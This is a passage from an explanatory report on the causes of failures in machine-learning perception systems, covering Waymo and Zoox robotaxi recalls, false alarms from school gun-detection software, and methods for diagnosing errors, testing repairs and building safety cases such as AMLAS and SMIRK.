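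But the Austin school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. By 1 December the district had counted 20 citations since the start of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), so at least eight were not among the 12 in Waymo's filing. They may have come after 14 November, the date of the last citation Waymo counted, or Waymo may have attributed them to other causes.

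NHTSA asked for much more detail in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It required Waymo to identify the causal factors in each incident and to supply video, along with the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. Investigators could use these records to check whether a car drove on because of a wrong prediction. NHTSA also asked what role Waymo's remote workers play when a car encounters a stopped bus.

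On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the worker replied.

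These facts are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It is unclear what the worker could see or why the software required the worker's input. But if the worker's wrong answer caused this incident, the November update could not have prevented it, because that update corrected a different mistake. Waymo might need to show its workers a clearer picture, train them better, or keep the car waiting whenever its sensors detect a stop arm.

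In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had counted came after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The agency also wants to know what caused these later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

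The query is not a finding that the update failed. Waymo's cars used the faulty software widely for only about two months, but they have driven for about a year since the update, and they now drive more than they used to. If there were 10 incidents in 18 million miles before the update and 12 in 153 million miles after it, most incidents would have come after the update even though the rate had fallen by about 86%. (The incident counts are invented.)

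The number of stopped school buses the cars met would be a better basis for comparison than miles, especially because schools close in summer. NHTSA asked Waymo for this number in December 2025. Waymo's point about citations is encouraging but incomplete, because a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation, as happened in the first event Waymo linked to the faulty software.

NHTSA opened a separate investigation in January 2026 after a Waymo struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica that month (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The NTSB is also investigating. Opening an investigation doesn't establish that the car made a recognition error, or any other error.

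### Freeway works, floods and smoke

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed freeway ramps and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make its cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed freeway lane and into active roadworks. A passenger in one May incident told CBS News that his car had sped up despite construction signs and flashing lights. On 19 May, Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it could identify and address the root causes.

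Waymo filed a recall of 3,871 vehicles in June. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it said the cars had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had not recognised the construction zone. Engineers can fix a failure to recognise the cones by improving the detector, but a better detector won't keep a car out of the closed lane if it recognises the cones and treats another hazard as more important. Waymo left the form's field for the cause empty, and the "and/or" could mean that it didn't know which mistake had occurred or that different cars had made different ones.

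On 2 July, Waymo amended its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), to describe its remedy, but the filing still contained the "and/or". The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote workers more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Its cars had begun driving on freeways again on 25 June.

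Repairing both possible causes was sensible, since waiting for a complete diagnosis would have delayed protection for road workers. But if the problem returns, outsiders won't be able to tell which repair was inadequate.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited three cars that had entered active roadworks near Burlingame and another that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles slowing traffic. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department said the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets too.

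The ban shows that the regulator considered the remedy inadequate, but not whether Waymo had misdiagnosed the earlier incidents, identified their causes but not fully fixed them, or encountered a new cause. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles to get the ban lifted. The company says that the recent construction incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so even accurate crash statistics would not have revealed them.

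Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, which Waymo says happens in unusual circumstances and for which it was still working on a remedy. The other concerns police officers and other emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The update for this problem was complete by 6 November. The blocked view may have had an effect like the lost tracking history in Tempe, but the public description is too short to establish that.

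In May 2026, Waymo issued a recall over how its cars handled flooded roads. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company explains that on faster roads, its cars might detect a flooded lane they could not safely cross and slow down, but fail to stop. The error was in how the cars responded to water they had already detected, so a more accurate water detector would not fix it.

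In July 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke* (Campbell, 2026) reported on a recall by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Smoke is the triggering condition, but it could cause different errors that engineers would need to repair differently. It might hide a fire engine from the cameras, or the software might mistake the smoke for a solid object.

### The weapon alarm in Baltimore County

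On 20 October 2025, police outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County pointed guns at a 16-year-old student who had been holding a crisp packet, and handcuffed him. The student said in WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* that about eight police cars arrived. The school's gun detection software, made by Omnilert, had raised a false alarm, but the school system's safety staff cancelled it long before the police came.

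Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence of events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert's system sends an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | Safety staff and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
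| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The principal did not know the alert had been cancelled, according to findings by Maryland's Inspector General for Education quoted in The Baltimore Banner. The principal received the alert as a text message, opened the video and paused it to enlarge the student's hand. The inspector general found that someone doing this on a phone could overlook the separate message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed that message only after speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

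Fifteen people received the original alert, ten of them from the police department. The school system says it notifies most staff only for awareness, and that they should take no further action once safety staff have cancelled an alert. In practice, anyone who saw the alert and missed the cancellation could start a police response. Reviewers had rejected a possible gun, but by the time officers arrived, they were looking for a person with a weapon.

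The cause of the original false alarm is less clear. A company spokesperson said the lighting on the crisp packet and other problems with the image had caused it. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, not to the packet alone. The student was holding an unidentified item near his hip that extended slightly beyond his fingers. Both explanations could be partly right. Engineers could test them by running the same model on edited versions of the image, one with the packet removed and another with the lighting changed.

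The student is Black, and his grandfather believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found that the software "did not show any bias", explaining that it analyzes moving objects and not a person's race or gender. This is weak evidence that the software treats students equally, because a detector can raise more false alarms for one group without receiving any information about race, for example if it performs worse on dark skin against a dark background. Testing for this would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have contacted the police about white students, which no test of the software could answer.

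School officials initially said the system had worked as intended. Reviewers did catch the error within about two minutes, but cancelling an alert achieves little if somebody can still act on it 11 minutes later. The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. Investigators could not verify that staff had attended the original training because the school system provided no attendance records.

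The school system agreed to adopt the recommendations and retrained its administrators and police partners in November 2025. It may take a long time to learn whether these changes worked, because the alerts rarely require a call to the police. Replacing the original image with a prominent cancellation notice would be more reliable, because nobody would have to notice a second message. The incident also led to a lawsuit in November 2026, and its claims remain allegations.

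Human review, which had worked in the Baltimore County case, failed to stop a false alarm in Florida. In December 2025, ZeroEyes' software flagged a student carrying a clarinet at a middle school in Oviedo. One of the company's reviewers also judged that the clarinet might be a gun, and the school went into lockdown. ZeroEyes defended the decision, saying the student had held the clarinet like a rifle.

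Clearer cancellation messages would not have helped in Florida, because nobody cancelled the alert. The reviewer might have needed more video, a view from a second camera or more time, but each would also delay the response to a real gun. Human review requires both a correct judgement and a reliable way to pass it on, although it is sometimes presented as a single safeguard.

### How often was the recognition model the decisive cause?

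According to Waymo, the failures behind the flood and school-bus recalls occurred after recognition. The models in Tempe and Baltimore County did make recognition errors, but a better tracker in Tempe and a clearer message in Baltimore County could have prevented the harm. The January bus incident seems to have depended on a remote worker's answer. Phoenix is the clearest example of a recognition failure, because Waymo reports that its cars did not recognise the ramp closure signs. The public explanations of the Bay Area roadworks and the Zoox recall don't establish whether recognition failed.

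Whether a cause is "decisive" depends partly on which fixes people consider. If Omnilert's software had ignored the crisp packet, the principal would have had no alert to misread. But no detector avoids every false alarm, and the school system could improve its messages without waiting for a better detector. Clearer messages would also limit the harm from future false alarms, whatever object triggers them.

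We can't estimate from these cases what share of all failures begins outside the recognition model, because they are not a representative sample. Most of them involve one company, whose cars have several kinds of sensor and send back detailed records. A cheaper system with a single camera may fail at recognition more often. The cases also became public because somebody noticed them. School buses carry cameras, and a student at gunpoint knows that something has gone wrong, but a missed tumour or gun is much easier to overlook.

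Some causes are also easier to investigate than others. Investigators can read a braking rule or check when someone sent a cancellation message, but they can't explain a trained model's mistake by reading its parameters. Companies may therefore find causes outside the model more easily, and describe them more clearly in their filings, even if recognition errors are just as common.

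## What does a known cause add to the case that a system is safe?

A company that knows why its system failed can choose a repair that fits the cause and give a regulator or buyer a specific reason to expect fewer failures of that kind. How much this strengthens the safety case depends on whether the diagnosis is right, whether the repair works, and how many other causes remain.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

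Some remedies remove a cause and others only limit its effects. Adding dusk images to the training data can make a detector better at dusk. Forbidding the car to drive itself at dusk leaves the detector as weak as before, and the car then needs a reliable way to recognise dusk. Every remedy also has its own way of going wrong:

| Cause | Remedy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training images of a condition | Collect more, and change the collection plan | Any new images might have helped as much |
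| Inconsistent labels | Rewrite the labelling instructions and relabel | The test set may still have the old labels |
| A shortcut | Collect images in which the cue and the label disagree | The model may switch to another shortcut |
| A camera that can't capture enough detail | Add lighting or a second sensor | The second sensor may fail in the same weather |
| Conditions beyond the system's ability | Narrow the operational design domain | The system may not notice that it has left the domain |
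| Inputs unlike the training data | Add a runtime monitor | The monitor may reject correct outputs |
| People acting on a wrong or cancelled output | Change the procedure | Staff may not follow it under pressure |

The retraining experiments with HUDD and SAFE showed that engineers can easily credit a diagnosis with an improvement that would mostly have come from retraining on random new images. Companies can also combine remedies. For example, a car maker that needs a winter to collect dusk images can restrict its cars to daylight in the meantime.

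### Correcting answers after the model has given them

Engineers can sometimes reduce errors without knowing their cause. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) corrected some of a trained model's answers without changing the model. In their main medical experiment, the model sorted photographs of skin lesions into seven types, four benign and three malignant. They counted an error as dangerous if the model confused a benign lesion with a malignant one, and as mild if it confused two benign types or two malignant types.

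1. The original model estimates a probability for each of the seven types.
2. An added classifier looks only at these probabilities and predicts whether the model's answer is wrong.
3. If it predicts an error, a second added classifier uses the same probabilities to predict whether the error is dangerous.
4. If it predicts a dangerous error, the program replaces the answer with the most probable type from the other group.

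For example, the model might assign a probability of 0.45 to a harmless mole and 0.40 to melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If both added classifiers raise a warning, the program changes the answer from mole to melanoma. On 1,512 test images, this procedure reduced dangerous errors from 220 to 145 (34.1%).

| Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benign lesion called malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Malignant lesion called benign | 67 | 70 |
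| Wrong type of benign lesion | 64 | 78 |
| Wrong type of malignant lesion | 30 | 27 |
| All errors | 314 | 250 |

Dangerous errors fell only because there were fewer false alarms. This could spare many patients an unnecessary biopsy, but the number of missed malignant lesions rose slightly. The rise may be due to chance. If it is not, the procedure prevented 78 false alarms but caused three more misses, so it did more good than harm only if one miss is less harmful than 26 false alarms.

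The same method did better on images of prostate tissue. Missed cancers fell from 136 to 115, and false alarms from 55 to 52.

The added classifiers also made many mistakes. On the skin images, about a third of the answers that the first classifier flagged as errors were actually correct, and its published scores imply that it found only about 39% of the model's errors. On the prostate images, about half of its warnings were wrong, and it found roughly a tenth of the errors.

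A simpler change, training the model to choose only between benign and malignant, would have brought most of the benefit. When Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates trained the same kind of model this way, it put 89.4% of lesions in the correct group, compared with 85.5% for the original model and 90.4% for the corrected version. Neither change would help a clinic discover, for example, that its errors come from a badly focused camera.

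### Acting on the worst case

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, started from a known cause. They simulated a car that keeps to its lane and follows another vehicle, using two learned models to estimate its position in the lane, its direction and the gap ahead. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering programs into 54 scenarios. When the car received the true values from the simulator, it was safe in all 54. With the models' estimates, it left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in 45, all in fog and rain. None of these failures would therefore have happened without errors in the estimates.

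The researchers then trained another network on about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true values. Given a new estimate, this network produces a set of real situations that could have led to that estimate, and the car acts on the most dangerous one. For example, if the estimated gap is 30 metres and the set contains gaps from 22 to 34 metres, the car behaves as if the gap were 22 metres.

Miao and colleagues proved that the car stays safe under certain assumptions, above all that the set always contains the real situation. In the simulator, the correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and increased the average completion time by only 2.8%. In the other 12, the real situation had fallen outside the set, according to the logs. On test data not used to train the network, the set contained the real situation 91.2% of the time.

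This explanation is probably incomplete, because the result depended heavily on the steering program. Each program had 15 unsafe scenarios on the same roads and in the same weather. The correction fixed all 15 with one program, 12 with another and only 6 with the third.

The set probably left out the real situation in some of the successful runs too. If a run contained 50 independent estimates, the set would have a 0.912⁵⁰ chance, or about 1%, of being right every time. Real estimates are not independent, so the chance is higher, but someone should check the successful runs before attributing the failures to the set alone. Perhaps one steering program worked better with a wrong set than the others did. In these tests, choosing that program along with the correction would have prevented all 12 remaining failures.

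### When one repair causes another error

A repair can also make a model worse in ways its developers don't expect. Li and colleagues (2023) found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others, according to *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of research on language models. The survey adds that the problem is harder when developers don't know which shortcuts a model uses.

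The X-ray models show how this could happen. Suppose a model recognises the source of an image from both its lettering and its sharpness. If the developers cover the letters and retrain the model, sharpness still separates the positive images from the negative ones, so the new model may depend on it more. The developers test both versions on three groups of 1,000 images, with these invented results:

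| Test images | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues suggest the right answer | 20 | 25 |
| Lettering suggests the wrong answer | 300 | 40 |
| Sharpness suggests the wrong answer | 60 | 220 |
| All 3,000 | 380 | 285 |

A hospital whose machine takes unusually sharp or blurred pictures could be worse off with the new model, even though the model makes fewer errors in total. Developers who checked only images with misleading letters would miss this and think they had removed 87% of the errors.

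Developers use regression tests to check that a change hasn't damaged something that used to work. After a repair to a recognition model, they should test:

- the original errors, and new images taken in the same conditions;
- every other slice that matters for safety, including those with good results before the repair;
- images in which each other known shortcut suggests the wrong answer;
- the complete system, since a tracker or braking rule tuned to the old model may not suit the new one.

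Testers should count misses and false alarms separately, which would have revealed the problem with the skin images immediately. They should also look for images that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, because there can be many of these even when the total number of errors stays the same. Each slice also has to contain enough images to distinguish a real change from chance. With 100 images, an increase in the error rate from 1% to 3% means two more errors, which could easily be chance.

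### What a safety case contains

A safety case brings such results together in an argument. It starts with a main claim, such as "the car is acceptably safe on these roads", and divides it into smaller claims until test results or other evidence can support each one. It also states the argument's assumptions. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation.

A good safety case also records doubts. Suppose engineers claim that a detector finds pedestrians well enough at dusk, based on a test in a simulator. A critic might suspect that some test labels are wrong, accept the results but doubt that they apply to real roads at dusk, or know of a real pedestrian the detector missed. The engineers can answer each doubt with more evidence, weaken the claim, or leave the doubt open and say so.

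The main claim may be false even if every smaller claim supporting it is true. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from a consortium of car makers, suppliers, consultancies and academics, divides the claim that personal road transport does not harm people into claims about the vehicle, its occupants, and the road network with its supporting services. These parts can interact in unexpected ways. One organisation can also make a wrong assumption about another's work, and nobody is responsible for checking all these assumptions. The overlooked cancellation message in Baltimore County exposed a gap of this kind.

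Many safety cases for machine learning follow a method called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, from the University of York. It has six stages:

1. Engineers work out what the learned component must do to keep the whole system safe.
2. They turn this into requirements that they can test, such as a maximum rate of misses.
3. They specify, collect and check the data, and keep separate sets for training, for the developers' own tests and for final verification.
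4. They train the model and test it.
5. They test the finished model on the verification data, which must not have influenced its training.
6. They install the model in the system and test the two together.

The engineers produce an argument for each of these stages and return to an earlier stage if they find a problem. AMLAS calls for 34 documents and other pieces of evidence, including a log of the system's erroneous behaviour.

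### SMIRK, a published safety case

SMIRK, the open demonstrator of pedestrian braking, has a complete safety case that follows AMLAS. Borg and colleagues limited SMIRK to a very small operational design domain: country roads in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. They warn against using it in a real vehicle.

A radar finds objects ahead and estimates the time to a collision. If this is under four seconds, the detector examines the camera image. If the detector reports a pedestrian, a runtime monitor compares the image with what it learned from the training data, and a few rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes.

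The monitor is an autoencoder, a model that compresses each image into a much smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Because it learned to do this on the training images, it tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. If the rebuilt image differs from the original by more than a threshold, the monitor rejects the detection. This is meant to prevent false alarms, which the team considered especially hard to control. A driver can brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but can't do much when the car brakes suddenly for no reason.

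Engineers who had not worked on the model then tested it on the verification data:

| Requirement | Detector alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93% correct within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% misses within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1 false alarms per 100 images within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Two or more misses in at most 3% of five-frame sequences | 0.13% | 2.3% |

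SMIRK met all four limits only with the monitor, because the detector alone raised too many false alarms. Within 80 metres, the monitor reduced false alarms from 330 to 23 but increased misses from 210 to 2,972. All the additional misses were within 50 metres of the car.

The last limit in the table is also weaker than the one Borg and colleagues originally set. They had allowed SMIRK to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but they judged the results against a limit of 3%. With the monitor, SMIRK met the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

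The team also divided the results into slices. These are the misses at all distances, with about 69,300 images in each slice:

| Slice | Detector alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 54 | 2,600 |
| Women | 74 | 87 |
| Children | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, where the limits don't apply. The result for men is more worrying, because they account for 92% of the misses the monitor added. The monitor appears biased against men.

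However, each of these slices contains only one simulated person. The man is a construction worker, and the training data contained two men in other clothes but no construction workers, so his clothes may have caused the problem. Distance alone can't explain it, because the woman and the child followed the same set of paths. Engineers could test this by changing only his clothes. If the clothes are the cause, adding more men in suits to the training data won't help, and the system is most likely to ignore people who work on roads.

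Once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object in all later frames, so one wrong rejection can mean the car never brakes for it.

In tests of the complete system, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. It prevented 23 collisions, and in the other two the pedestrian started only 15 to 20 metres away. It never braked for the simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, that stood in for harmless objects. Tests with these shapes are weak evidence of how SMIRK would react to a dog or a bin, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this is a particular weakness of simulated data.

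Only four of the 25 scenarios showed the construction worker, and the team repeated each with small random changes, for a total of eight tests. Even if the tests were independent, eight successes would be compatible with a failure rate as high as about 30%. The team had chosen the 25 scenarios from 2,430 possible ones so that every pair of conditions appeared together at least once. Tests chosen this way could fail to reveal a failure that requires three conditions, such as the miss caused jointly by dusk, a dark coat and a parked van.

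### The documents that ISO/PAS 8800 expects

The stop-sign example published by BSI, the British standards body, shows what a car maker would have to produce. Hawkins lists the results of each phase:

| Phase | Expected results |
|---|---|
| Safety requirements | A definition of the inputs, the requirements themselves, and the known insufficiencies with the inputs they affect |
| Design | The architecture, the development process and the finished component |
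| Data | A plan for the dataset's whole life, requirements for the data, and evidence from each step and from safety analyses |
| Verification and validation | A verification report, the integrated system and a validation report |

A diagnosis is most useful for the list of known insufficiencies. The AI team must tell the developers of the surrounding system where the model does not meet its requirements, so that they can compensate.

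For example, to test the effect of fog, the team adds more and more artificial haze to its images and finds that the model meets its target, a mean average precision of 0.90, up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins suggests that the car maker could allow the system to operate only up to a certain level of fog. The car would then need a way to measure fog, and the engineers would have to work out how much real fog on a road corresponds to a haze level of 0.5.

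The target also needs a justification. The score combines several kinds of error, so a model might reach 0.90 and still miss too many signs. The team has to show that a model with this score also meets the separate safety requirements, including the limit on misses and an accuracy of 1.2 metres for the position of each sign.

People who did not develop the model prepare the verification data. They add combinations of conditions that were difficult for drivers or earlier automated systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. If the model fails on one of these, the team can trace the cause and add the result to the list of insufficiencies.

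### What a diagnosis can support

Knowing the cause of a class of errors helps engineers put an upper bound on how often those errors occur. Suppose 2% of the pedestrians a car meets appear at dusk, and engineers have fixed a weakness that made the detector miss some of them. They test the new detector on 3,000 independent pedestrians at dusk without a miss. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that the miss rate at dusk is below 0.1%, so dusk misses affect fewer than 2 in 100,000 of all pedestrians. A random sample would need about 150,000 pedestrians to include as many at dusk. The bound depends on the share of pedestrians who appear at dusk, so if that share rises to 10% in winter, the bound rises to 10 in 100,000.

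A diagnosis can also support the claim that a remedy deals with the cause. The evidence is a comparison in which only the remedy changes, along with regression tests for new errors.

If engineers know what triggers an error, they may be able to build a simpler monitor. A light sensor can detect dusk directly, and engineers can measure how often it fails. SMIRK's monitor has the much harder task of detecting images that are unfamiliar in any way. Some known triggers are harder to detect than dusk. A monitor for pedestrians in unusual clothes would have to recognise those pedestrians reliably, and a car that could already do that would have little need for the monitor.

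Finally, a company that knows the cause of an error can make a more informed judgment about the residual risk. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 allows several principles for deciding whether that risk is acceptable. A company might show that the new system is at least as safe as the one it replaces, that its benefits outweigh any new risks, or that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend linking each cause in a cause tree to the situations in which it matters, and setting a test target for each situation.

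### Causes that nobody has found

Explaining every known failure does not show that no unknown causes remain. Other causes may have produced failures that nobody noticed, or may not have produced any yet.

Statistics can give a rough estimate of how many problems reviewers have missed. Borg and colleagues applied a method called capture-recapture to the written specifications for SMIRK. Several reviewers looked for problems separately and then compared their lists. If the lists overlap a lot, the reviewers have probably found most of the problems.

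The same method could be applied to types of failure. If one team finds *n*₁ types, another finds *n*₂, and *m* types are on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

With 20 types on one list, 15 on the other and 10 on both, the estimated total is 30. The teams have found 25 different types between them, so about five remain to be found. This assumes that the teams work independently and that every type is equally easy to find. Two teams that use the same simulator will tend to find the same easy types, so the estimate will probably be too low.

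Another method, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the number of failure types that have occurred only once. If engineers have sorted 200 failures into types and 12 of those types contain a single failure, the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is about 12/200, or 6%. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide the types. It also assumes that future failures will come from the same conditions, which is wrong if the company expands to a snowy city or if an attacker is looking for new weaknesses. Neither method estimates how dangerous the unseen failures are.

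### Convenient causes and independent checks

A company has an incentive to accept a diagnosis that costs little to act on. If it blames a single software update, it can replace the update and close the case. If it blames how it collects all its data, it may have to retrain and retest every model. The less expensive diagnosis may well be right, or it may explain only some of the incidents. NHTSA is still examining whether Waymo's school-bus update worked.

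Engineers can make this mistake in good faith, since they often stop looking once they have found a plausible cause. They can guard against it by writing down, before testing a repair, which results would show that the diagnosis was wrong, and by checking whether the suspected cause was also present when the system worked. They should also record in the safety case the explanations they rejected, and why, so that others can reconsider them if the failures return.

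It also helps if someone else can examine the evidence. The engineers who verified SMIRK came from a different company than the model's developers, although both companies belonged to the same research project. The team published its requirements alongside its results, so any reader can see that the requirements and results use different limits, or that the "male" slice contains only a construction worker.

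Car makers and vendors rarely publish a full safety case, but they could give one to a regulator or an independent assessor in confidence. MISRA recommends that organisations at least openly document their important assumptions about one another. For example, a gun-detection vendor could tell schools that its safety case relies on staff seeing a cancellation within a minute. A school could then test this with a drill.
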